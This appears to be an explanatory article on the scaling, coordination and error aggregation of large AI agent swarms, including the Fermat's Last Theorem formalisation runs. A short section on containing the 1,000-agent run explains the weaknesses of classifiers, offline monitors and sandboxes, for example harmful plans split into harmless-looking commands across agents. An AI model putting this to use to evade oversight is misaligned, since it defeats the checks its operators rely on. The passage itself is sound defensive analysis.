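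### The 17-fold error figure and other revisions

The main results were similar after the revision. The largest gain on finance went from 80.9% to 80.8%, and the losses on crafting still range from 39% to 70%. The average effect of using a team, across all benchmarks and arrangements, went from −3.5% to −0.3%.

The best-known number from the study needs more care. In a post for the public, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. They described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The study gives a formula:

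error amplification = the team's failure rate / the single agent's failure rate

In the averages above, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents failed 53.4% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio for centralized teams is 1.0. A ratio of 17.2 is impossible on this measure because even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.9.

The latest version keeps both numbers but labels them "trace-level", which means the researchers calculated them from the tokens in the agents' working records instead of from the results. The decentralized teams scored 7.8 and the hybrid teams 5.1. These figures may reflect how much goes wrong while the agents work, but they don't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, and that teams whose agents check one another made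 22.7% fewer on average. In their statistical analysis, the trace-level measure had no significant effect on success by itself.

The direction of the finding is still plausible, because agents that never see each other's work can't correct it, and independent teams had the lowest average success. But the evidence supports only a modest disadvantage. A later section covers how errors spread through a swarm.

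Two other claims became weaker. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the best arrangement from the task, the model and the team's behaviour. It still picks the right arrangement for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, but its *R*², the share of the variation in success that it explains, fell from 0.513 in Kim and Liu's post to 0.373 in the latest version. When the researchers tried it on three newer models doing web research, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would win, but a centralized or decentralized team won in all three cases.

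They also propose a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but it seems less robust than that. Their strictest test supports the result that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easier for teams, but not the result that extra agents help less as the single agent gets better (*p* = 0.105). The rule makes sense, since a system that is already good has less room to improve, but the crafting game and the finance questions differ in more than the single agent's score.

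None of these teams had more than nine agents, so the study doesn't show what happens with a thousand. The number of turns grew roughly as team size to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. That is close to the quadratic growth in Brooks's law. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a related pattern for building web applications, where the tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

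### One agent with the same budget

When a swarm beats one agent, it has usually also used far more computation, so the comparison is unfair. An early example is Anthropic's research system of June 2025, in which a lead agent started others to search in parallel. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, a figure Kim and colleagues cite in their review of earlier work.

Some newer comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams with four or five workers outscored a single agent on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. But the teams cost substantially more, made at least twice as many tool calls and took longer to finish. They gained most on the easier tasks.

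*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent and finds no advantage for the team. At equal inference cost, the team's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.80). When the team could use two to three times as much computation, both scored 73.9%. However, the team's agents worked in a chain that began with a planner, so the experiment tests whether separate roles help, not what a swarm gains from working in parallel.

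Wang and colleagues give the best evidence in favour of teams. They compared different ways of using the same number of agents, each running for the same time. Agents in a team had no manager or assigned roles, but could post and read notes on a shared forum. On one machine-learning task, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. Both used ten agents for the same time, so the difference must come from what the agents shared.

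On the four tasks where the researchers tried them, teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64. Ten teams of ten, with the scorer picking the best result, beat one team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents who had never communicated. Wang and colleagues' model explains why dividing agents into several cooperating teams works best. Cooperation raises a team's average score, and having several teams gives the scorer several results to choose from. One large team produces only one result, so the scorer has no alternative if that team settles on a poor approach.

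Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. With only ten teams per task, each result depends on the single best team, so one lucky run could decide it. At half the budget, the teams won on 11 of the 12 tasks, and that comparison depends less on luck because it averages over many possible selections of five teams. The largest difference at the full budget came on a hard task in formal mathematics, where the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

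Giving a single agent more time helped very little. On the machine-learning task, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working as a team for 6 hours, at the same cost, gained 5.4 points. No single agent ran for 1,000 hours in this study, but the slow improvement suggests that it would not have caught up with 100 agents working for 10 hours each.

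Using a better model can still help more than using a team. On the formal mathematics task, one agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat a team of ten. But a team running on the small model costs about as much as one or two Sol agents, and at the price of five Sol agents, the teams won on four of eight tasks.

So a swarm can beat one agent at equal cost if a reliable scorer exists and the agents have something useful to tell each other. Wang and colleagues found that their teams did worse with a manager assigning the work, while Kim and colleagues saw their largest gain with an orchestrator. The tasks probably explain the difference. A finance question has separate parts to assign, while ten agents all trying to make one program faster benefit more from learning quickly which ideas worked.

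### Does more speed make a swarm more capable?

Finishing sooner is useful, but much of the excitement about swarms comes from the hope that enough agents could solve problems that no single agent could. Some forecasters expect millions of agents to improve AI through research, with each improvement making the next one come faster.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, argued against this in October 2026. He accepts that agents working in parallel solve many problems sooner. But he argues that adding agents does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems they can solve, which he treats as a measure of intelligence, and that the gains are at most logarithmic in the best data on larger teams. If gains are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, so going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 helps only as much as going from 1 to 10. In some experiments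 the gains shrink even faster.

Naam contrasts this with what forecasters assume. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. If that held for every doubling, software would improve 24 times as fast with ten times the labour. Ord's estimate for swarms would give a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6 for each doubling, although he measured something different.

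Naam also points to OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. In an earlier post, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going.

The evidence from existing teams, including the studies above, supports his case well, but the case depends on two less secure steps. First, he extrapolates curves from about 100 agents to a billion, which no experiment can support yet. Second, he relies on test scores. A score capped at 100 has to flatten as agents approach it, even if their ability keeps growing, and two of the teams of 50 in Wang and colleagues' study reached the maximum on one task. A shortage of chips, rather than ideas, may also have limited OpenAI's experiments, in which case more tokens would not have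 produced more experiments, however clever the agents were.

Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes a more general argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He reasons that a second car factory makes more cars, but a second research team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Research speeds up only as far as people can divide it into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this *parallelization technology*. Examples include the system that lets Claude agents work as a team and an accurate simulator that would let engineers test many factory designs at once.

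In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. If a lab has a million agents but can usefully coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until coordination improves. If parallelization technology improved as fast as the number of agents grew, an explosion in AI research would go ahead as forecasters expect. If it improved more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion would come later and build more slowly. If it improved only as fast as technology in general, research might speed up without accelerating indefinitely.

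Trammell does not say which of these is likely, and he still thinks that automating research would probably lead to an explosion. He also thinks AI teams may be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new agents start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and logs without years of training. He expects this to produce one large but limited jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of a model currently share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

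His proposed test would be cheap enough to run now. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. They could then see how large a group can get before its agents start repeating each other's work, and whether better tools raise that limit.

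People who expect more from swarms can reasonably object that most of the evidence so far comes from models that nobody had trained to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would move from prompting to training for teamwork, and OpenAI has since done so. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The teams in Kim and colleagues' study ran on models from that period or slightly later, so their results may reflect a lack of training in teamwork more than a limit on what teams can do.

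There is also some evidence that teams can do what a single agent can't. In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, reported that teams scored higher on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. These results are a counterexample to the view that more agents only add speed, though they cover few tasks.

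The most persuasive reply is that swarms do mainly add speed, but that speed is enough. A swarm that runs experiments on how to build better models does not become more intelligent itself, but it helps produce a more intelligent model sooner, for example a year earlier. Brown doubts that this will make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he does not rule out a factor of three.

By Amdahl's law, research can go three times as fast only if agents can take over and divide at least two thirds of the work, measured by the time it takes now. For research to go 100 times as fast, they would need to take over and divide at least 99%. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and Trammell notes that more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run finish sooner. If waiting for such runs takes up half of a project's time, a swarm that does everything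 else instantly can only double the project's speed.

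## Keeping hundreds of agents on one project

Amdahl's law assumes that agents working at the same time don't interfere with each other. That is nearly true when each agent studies a different gene. But when hundreds of agents write one program or one long proof, each keeps changing the work that the others have to build on.

Most such projects keep their files in Git, a program that records changes and combines them. An agent works on a *branch*, its own version of the project, and then *merges* its changes into the main version. If another agent has changed the same lines in the meantime, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to work out what the combined text should be.

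*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes a severe case of agents interfering with each other's work. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, had a swarm rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. In about two hours, an early version of the swarm recorded 68,000 changes and more than 70,000 merge conflicts. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, had 7,771 conflicts. Agents that ran into a conflict tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor had to pause the run, which had also produced three separate packages for database queries because agents planning different parts had designed the same component without knowing about each other.

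Duplicated work is harder to notice when every copy is correct. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues at Meta (2026) used about 30,000 agents over a week to translate a 500-page combinatorics textbook into Lean. Agents working on three topics each wrote their own definition of the same object. The definitions were equivalent, but a result proved for one could not be used directly with the others. An agent then wrote a shared definition to replace all three, which briefly left the project with four. One part of the project never switched because 8,000 lines of code already depended on its version.

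A worse problem arose with an operation called the Bender–Knuth involution, which the textbook takes five pages to define. Agents wrote two definitions of it, each wrong in a different way. Some results that depended on these definitions were still true, and agents proved them. Others were false, and the agents that tried to prove them left comments and counterexamples, then moved on. The project contained enough information to work out what was wrong, but no agent combined it.

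Agents also compete for memory, disk space and processing time. When Martin and colleagues put 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of one of these. Meta used eight machines with shared file storage, and copying and building the project sometimes overloaded the storage. Agents that the system dropped after such problems used about half of the project's tokens, while agents whose work entered the main version used only a fifth.

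### Older failures and new bureaucracy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of earlier systems into 14 types. Some come from poor design or instructions, for example when an agent repeats a finished step or doesn't know when to stop. Others arise between agents, when one withholds information another needs or ignores what another reported. The rest concern checking, for example when an agent stops too early or approves a wrong result.

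Those systems had only a few agents each and ran on models such as GPT-4o, so how often each type of failure occurred in them is a poor guide to how often it would occur among a thousand agents running on a 2026 model. The types are still useful. The Bender–Knuth trouble combined poor communication with weak checking, even though Meta's agents ran on the much newer Claude Opus 4.5. The accounts from Meta and Cursor each describe one developer's projects, and neither measures how common such failures are in general.

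When Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta required agents to document what was blocking them and what should happen next, some became what the researchers call "LLM bureaucrats", which carefully recorded why a distant problem prevented them from working. With looser rules, agents took more initiative but duplicated code and ignored shared conventions. The researchers recommend giving agents more freedom at the start, when there is plenty of separate work, and tightening the rules towards the end.

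The Minecraft colony in which four agents spent 11 minutes on a fertilizer appointment is an informal example of the same problem. The colony's agents apparently ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, and according to Tom's Hardware, the testers said the behaviour felt similar to what they had seen in coding agents. In another of the testers' games, a software bug stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT-6.1 Sol team found the cause and shared ways around it, while several agents on the Claude team concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. These are anecdotes from a few games, but they show how much can depend on whether agents share what they discover.

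### Giving every agent the same picture of the project

One remedy is a *dependency graph* like AutoSwarm's. Prove2Me, a platform for writing computer-checked proofs, is built around one. An agent that finds a theorem too hard to prove directly can submit a proof that relies on several smaller statements, even if nobody has proved those yet. They then become tasks for other agents, and once all of them are proved, the original theorem is too.

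*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, a problem about the corners of a many-dimensional cube that a mathematician solved in 2019. One agent can show that the conjecture follows from a few facts about matrices while other agents are still proving those facts. A new agent doesn't need to know the project's history, because it can ask the platform which unproved statements are ready and start on one. The graph must not contain a loop, because if the proof of A uses B and the proof of B uses A, the agents have proved neither.

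Prove2Me also stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. In an ordinary Lean project, changing a file forces Lean to reprocess every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. On Prove2Me, other files refer to the statement, which stays the same when a proof arrives, so they don't need reprocessing. Agents cannot edit a published statement, so they can't break each other's work by rewriting one. However, this also means they can't fix a badly worded statement and have to post a corrected one instead. If a statement is false, an agent can submit a proof that it is false, so the others know to stop trying to prove it.

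Meta's system had no dependency graph. Its agents noted dependencies in their comments unprompted, but the system didn't use these notes and kept restarting agents on tasks that were still blocked. Agents that reported being blocked used about a tenth of all tokens. The researchers eventually paused the run and had a few agents write a detailed report on the dependencies. After that, more of the work succeeded.

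A graph lists the available tasks, but two agents may still pick the same one. A shared database can prevent this by recording which agent has claimed each task. Suppose two agents both see that task 17 is free. If each writes its name next to the task, the later entry overwrites the earlier one and both start work. In a *transaction*, the database checks that the task is free and records the claim as a single operation, so the slower agent finds the task taken and chooses another. The claim also needs a time limit, or a crashed agent will keep its task forever.

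Separate branches let agents write without disturbing each other, but the agents still have to combine their work. A *merge queue* takes finished changes in order, adds each to the current main version, builds the result, and accepts the change only if the build and other checks succeed. This keeps the main version working but limits how fast the project can grow. If a build takes five minutes, a queue that handles one change at a time accepts at most 12 an hour. A hundred agents that each finish a change every two hours would submit 50 an hour, so the backlog would grow by at least 38 changes an hour.

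That happened at Meta, where the main version had often changed by the time an agent's work reached the front of the queue. The agent then had to update its work and queue again. Some agents gave up and reported a problem instead. The system then assigned more agents to the reported problems, and their changes went into the same queue.

Testing changes in batches raises the limit. If 98% of changes are good and they don't conflict, a batch of ten passes 82% of the time, and one build then replaces ten. When a batch fails, the system can split it in half repeatedly until it finds the faulty change.

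A shared message board holds what a graph or queue leaves out, such as warnings and reasons for decisions. An agent writes a note once for everyone, so a thousand agents don't need half a million pairwise channels. Meta's board was a folder of text files, each describing one open problem. Cursor has a similar folder called the Field Guide, where agents record surprises for later agents. Every new agent starts with the guide's index in its context, so the agents have to keep the index within a fixed number of lines.

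Cursor's new swarm also requires the agents that plan the work to make design decisions themselves and ensure that the same question isn't decided in two parts of the project. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. When a file grows too large, the system blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up. Agents may change core code that many others depend on if they explain why in a comment. When a change breaks another agent's code, that agent finds the comment and adapts.

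When Cursor repeated the SQLite task with the same model, Grok 4.5, the new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts over four hours, compared with more than 70,000 for the old one. The most contested file had 47 conflicts, and the swarm built nine packages instead of 54. Cursor was testing its own product, and because it changed many things at once, we can't tell which remedy mattered most. But such a large difference with the same model is strong evidence that whether a swarm finishes can depend on coordination.

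### August 2026: Fermat's Last Theorem with a shared graph

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. For a computer to check the proof, someone has to write out every step a mathematician would skip, along with much of the earlier mathematics it relies on. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began doing this in Lean in 2024 and expected it to take years.

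The argument starts by assuming that a solution exists and using it to construct an elliptic curve, a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation. Barry Mazur's work shows that this curve must have a particular property, and Wiles's argument then shows that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet turns this into a modular form of a type that does not exist, so the solution cannot exist either. Agents can work on all three parts at once because each part needs only the statements of the others, not their proofs.

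Anthropic says its first attempts failed because the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind Prove2Me, says the agents also duplicated work. These attempts still contributed about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated lines. Anthropic then moved the project to Prove2Me, whose designer, Tianyi Peng, had joined the company.

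The successful run began on 7 August 2026 with dozens of Claude agents. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents built on Mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematics, and on two earlier projects, including the one at Imperial College. People occasionally encouraged the agents or suggested priorities, such as finishing Mazur's theorem soon.

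By the sixth day the agents had proved more than 10,000 theorems. Their plans were often too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. They completed the whole proof on 17 August, after 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Around 2.5 million of those lines are automatically generated boilerplate.

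Before an agent tried to prove a new statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. Anthropic reports that this caught several false statements early. On the second day, for example, an agent reviewed statements about the curve *y*² + *y* = *x*³ + *x*² − 9*x* − 15. Part of the check was arithmetic. At the point (5, 9), the left side is 81 + 9 = 90 and the right side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90, so the point lies on the curve. The agent then compared the full list of such points with what it knew from the mathematical literature.

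The agents also corrected each other's plans. One had based a proof on the claim that the denominators in certain infinite series stay below some limit. Another found a series whose denominators keep growing. The first agent checked the example, agreed and dropped its plan, noting that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true. Another agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, until a second noticed that the suggested proof relied on Ribet's theorem, which was expected to take months. Without that correction, an agent looking for a short task could have picked the lemma when nobody was ready to finish it.

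Claude chose most of these examples itself, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in them, so they are more useful as illustrations of the process than as evidence of how well it worked. Lean would have rejected any proof of a false statement anyway, so the early checks mainly saved time, as the Bender–Knuth case suggests, where agents kept returning to statements nobody could prove.

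It is unclear how much Prove2Me contributed to the success, because the failed attempts and the successful one were not a controlled comparison, and both organisations reporting on the platform have ties to its designer. But a dependency graph should solve the problem Anthropic describes, which is agents losing track of the project. Anthropic also reports a smaller success. Agents using three personal Claude subscriptions and coordinating only through Prove2Me took three days to write a Lean proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

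### November 2026: one lead and 999 helpers

Three months later, Anthropic tried again with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and far more agents, but without Prove2Me. Martin, Peng and colleagues gave the agents 60 statements to prove: the final theorem and 59 intermediate results. The agents also received the definitions these statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the usual proof, and 47 lemmas with proofs from the August run.

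Each agent had a *sandbox*, a closed-off virtual machine with Lean, Mathlib, a file editor and a command line. It also had its own Git branch and access to a shared SQL database, a standard type that can handle changes from a thousand agents at once. The researchers told the lead to divide the work among the helpers, but not how to do it or how to use the database. During the run, the lead received 19 automatic messages reminding it of the time left and encouraging it to continue.

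The Russian news report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how the lead agent created five database tables in the first ten minutes, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. The lead then gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers.

The lead abandoned this even split after about 27 minutes, when the team had proved three statements and the helpers considered 47 of the others too hard for the time they had. It set those 47 aside and moved almost all the helpers to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. The team then returned to the hard ones. Over time, the helpers began to create and claim subtasks without waiting for the lead, which reduced the delay from passing every decision through one agent.

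The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, the starting point of Wiles's argument. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. When little else remained, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They kept dividing pieces that were too large until they had a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem 18 minutes later.

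The agents worked without Prove2Me but recreated part of it. Their tree of subtasks recorded how large statements depended on smaller ones, and their database showed which tasks were finished and which still needed work. General tools were enough for this model, but the agents still needed some record of the project that all of them could read and change.

### Limits on what the agents could do

The November agents had no internet connection. Each sandbox connected only to a *gateway*, a program that passed requests to the Claude model, the Git repository and the database. This limited the damage a misbehaving agent could do outside the project and kept the agents from looking up the August proof, which Anthropic had published on GitHub.

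A *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe, checked every command and file edit before it ran. An offline monitor also reviewed each of the team's actions. Anthropic combined these measures because no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents, as Martin and colleagues write.

The layers have different weaknesses. A classifier can stop a dangerous command in time, but a harmful plan may consist of commands that look harmless one by one, especially if several agents carry out different parts. A monitor that compares many actions is more likely to recognise such a plan, but because it works offline, it may recognise it only after some of the damage is done. A sandbox doesn't depend on recognising bad behaviour, but the agents must have access to the shared database to do their work, so a bad instruction that one agent posts there can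 still reach the other 999.

### Comparing the two runs

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a SQL database |
| Starting material besides Mathlib | The goal in one line and two earlier projects | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved lemmas |
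| Human direction | Occasional priorities and encouragement | None during the run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | One seventh of that, or about 1.9 million lines |

The second run was about nine times as fast, but the thousand agents may not be the only reason. The newer model may be better at proofs, and it may have learned something during training from the August proof, which was public by then.

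The starting material probably made a large difference too. In August, the agents had to find out which intermediate results they needed and state them correctly in Lean. In November, they began with 59 such results and the definitions behind them. Gloeckle and colleagues note that definitions are often considered the hardest part of such a project, and that much of the rest depends on them. The November definitions had already supported a complete proof, so the agents could not repeat the Bender–Knuth mistake with them. A fair estimate of the November proof's cost would therefore include part of the August run.

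A better model, the supplied lemmas and less duplication could all have reduced the token count. The number of agents alone can't explain the drop, because adding agents normally increases the total work. Less duplication could also have shortened the proof. When Cursor ran its old and new swarms with the same pair of models, both passed every test of the SQLite task, but the old swarm's solution had 64,305 lines of code and the new one's had 9,908.

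The larger team may even have used its time less efficiently. If "dozens" means about 50, the August agents worked for roughly 13,000 agent-hours. The November agents worked for almost 29,000, even though they had a head start and produced a third as many tokens. Many of them may have spent much of the run waiting for Lean to process files or for other agents to finish. The researchers might reasonably accept this to get a result in little more than a day.

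To measure how much the number of agents matters, Anthropic would have to run the same model on the same 60 statements with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, several times each. Langlands–Tunnell would be the most informative part of the test. If 100 agents finished it almost as quickly as 750, most of the helpers assigned to it in November added little. If they took several times as long, the large team was worth using whenever speed mattered.

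## Combining many answers, and how errors spread

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could combine their work because Lean checked each piece against a fixed statement. Most tasks have no such check, so a swarm with a hundred answers to the same question needs another way to combine them into a single answer.

Combining the agents' answers is called *aggregation*. The agents can vote, and the swarm returns the most common answer or, for numbers, the average. A scorer can select the best answer. Or one agent can read all the answers and synthesise a new one, as an orchestrator does with its sub-agents' reports. Voting needs answers that can match, such as a choice from a list, and selection needs a scorer that can recognise a good answer. Synthesis works even for long reports that every agent would word differently, but the agent that combines them can make mistakes. Combining answers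 was also the weakest skill of the orchestrators in SwarmBench.

The method of choosing among answers can matter a great deal. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and the majority vote was right on 84.3% of them. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Selecting a correct answer whenever a model gave one would have beaten the vote by 14 percentage points, but it would have required judging the answers more accurately than any single model answered the questions.

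### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose *n* voters, an odd number, choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

*P* = Σ [ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) ], for *j* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

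where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above 0.5, *P* approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time.

The theorem assumes that voters do better than chance and that their errors are independent. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Independence matters because the 101 voters reach 98% accuracy by making their mistakes on different questions, so those who are wrong are outnumbered on most questions.

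### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) came close to meeting both conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of its moves right has a 37% chance of completing the first hundred without a mistake.

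The researchers gave each agent a single move to make. The agent received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. Several agents did this independently for every move, and the system accepted an answer once it had *k* more votes than any other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

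(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

| Required lead, *k* | Chance of no errors if *p* = 0.99 | Chance of no errors if *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 99.9999% |

With *p* = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at any one step about 99 times less likely. A much longer task therefore needs only a slightly larger lead.

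The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that made roughly one error per thousand responses of normal length. With *k* = 3, they solved the whole puzzle without a mistake, using at least 3.1 million responses. Each move depended on the one before, so only the votes on a move could run in parallel, and the extra agents improved reliability rather than speed.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every step has exactly one right answer under the given strategy, so a program can count votes by exact match. A short list describes the whole position, and an agent doesn't need to know how the disks got there. The steps are also about equally hard, and the researchers could measure *p* on a sample before paying for the full run.

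Most work has more than one correct answer, which makes votes harder to count. If ten agents write the same part of a program, they may produce ten different versions that all work, so no version gets more than one vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest letting a model decide which answers are equivalent, but that model can be wrong too. Larger steps also make voting expensive, because two agents rarely agree on every decision in a long sequence. By the researchers' cost formula, with *p* = 0.99 and the same *k*, giving each agent 100 moves instead of one makes the whole job 2.7 times as expensive, and giving each agent 1,000 makes it about 23,000 times as expensive.

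The agents also didn't have to find the strategy, because their prompts gave it to them. The researchers acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether agents can carry out a long plan, not whether they can devise one. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to divide up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved every problem that involved two five-digit numbers. This result is encouraging, though arithmetic problems still have a single right answer.

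Even in this puzzle, errors were not fully independent. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some agents read one list from the wrong end, so they treated disk 14 as the top disk when it was disk 2. The right move won, but voting can't fix a step that most agents get wrong. If *p* were 0.4 at a single step, requiring a lead of 3 votes would give the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 would give it less than 2% of the time.

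To reduce such shared mistakes, the system discarded very long or badly formatted responses, which tended to come from confused reasoning. This barely changed the overall error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

### How many independent votes a swarm has

Agents that run on the same model and read the same sources tend to be wrong about the same things. Let *r* be the correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that *n* such agents are worth about as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

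effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

A thousand agents with *r* = 0.2 therefore count as 1,000/200.8, or about five. The last column of the table uses the paper's approximation to estimate the accuracy of a majority vote when each agent is right 60% of the time.

| Error correlation, *r* | Effective votes of 10 agents | Effective votes of 100 agents | Effective votes of 1,000 agents | Accuracy of a vote by 1,000 agents |
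|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 61% |

The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between agents' errors. This limit has the same form as Amdahl's law, with *r* in place of the share of work that must happen in order. A swarm may get most of its reliability from the first ten agents, even if its speed keeps improving substantially up to a hundred.

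*r* measures only whether agents are wrong together, not whether they give the same wrong answer. The difference matters when there are more than two options. If 40 of 100 agents give the right answer, it wins the vote easily when the other 60 are spread about evenly over four wrong answers, but loses when all 60 choose the same one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. It used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors,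 even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. When a key is wrong, all the models that know the right answer appear to make the same error, and this happens more often with better models. But tempting wrong options would have the same effect, and they could actually lead a vote to the wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement they would expect by chance:

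similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, if two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, they exceed that rate by 9 points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This also weakens AI review, since a reviewer may miss the same mistakes that the author did.

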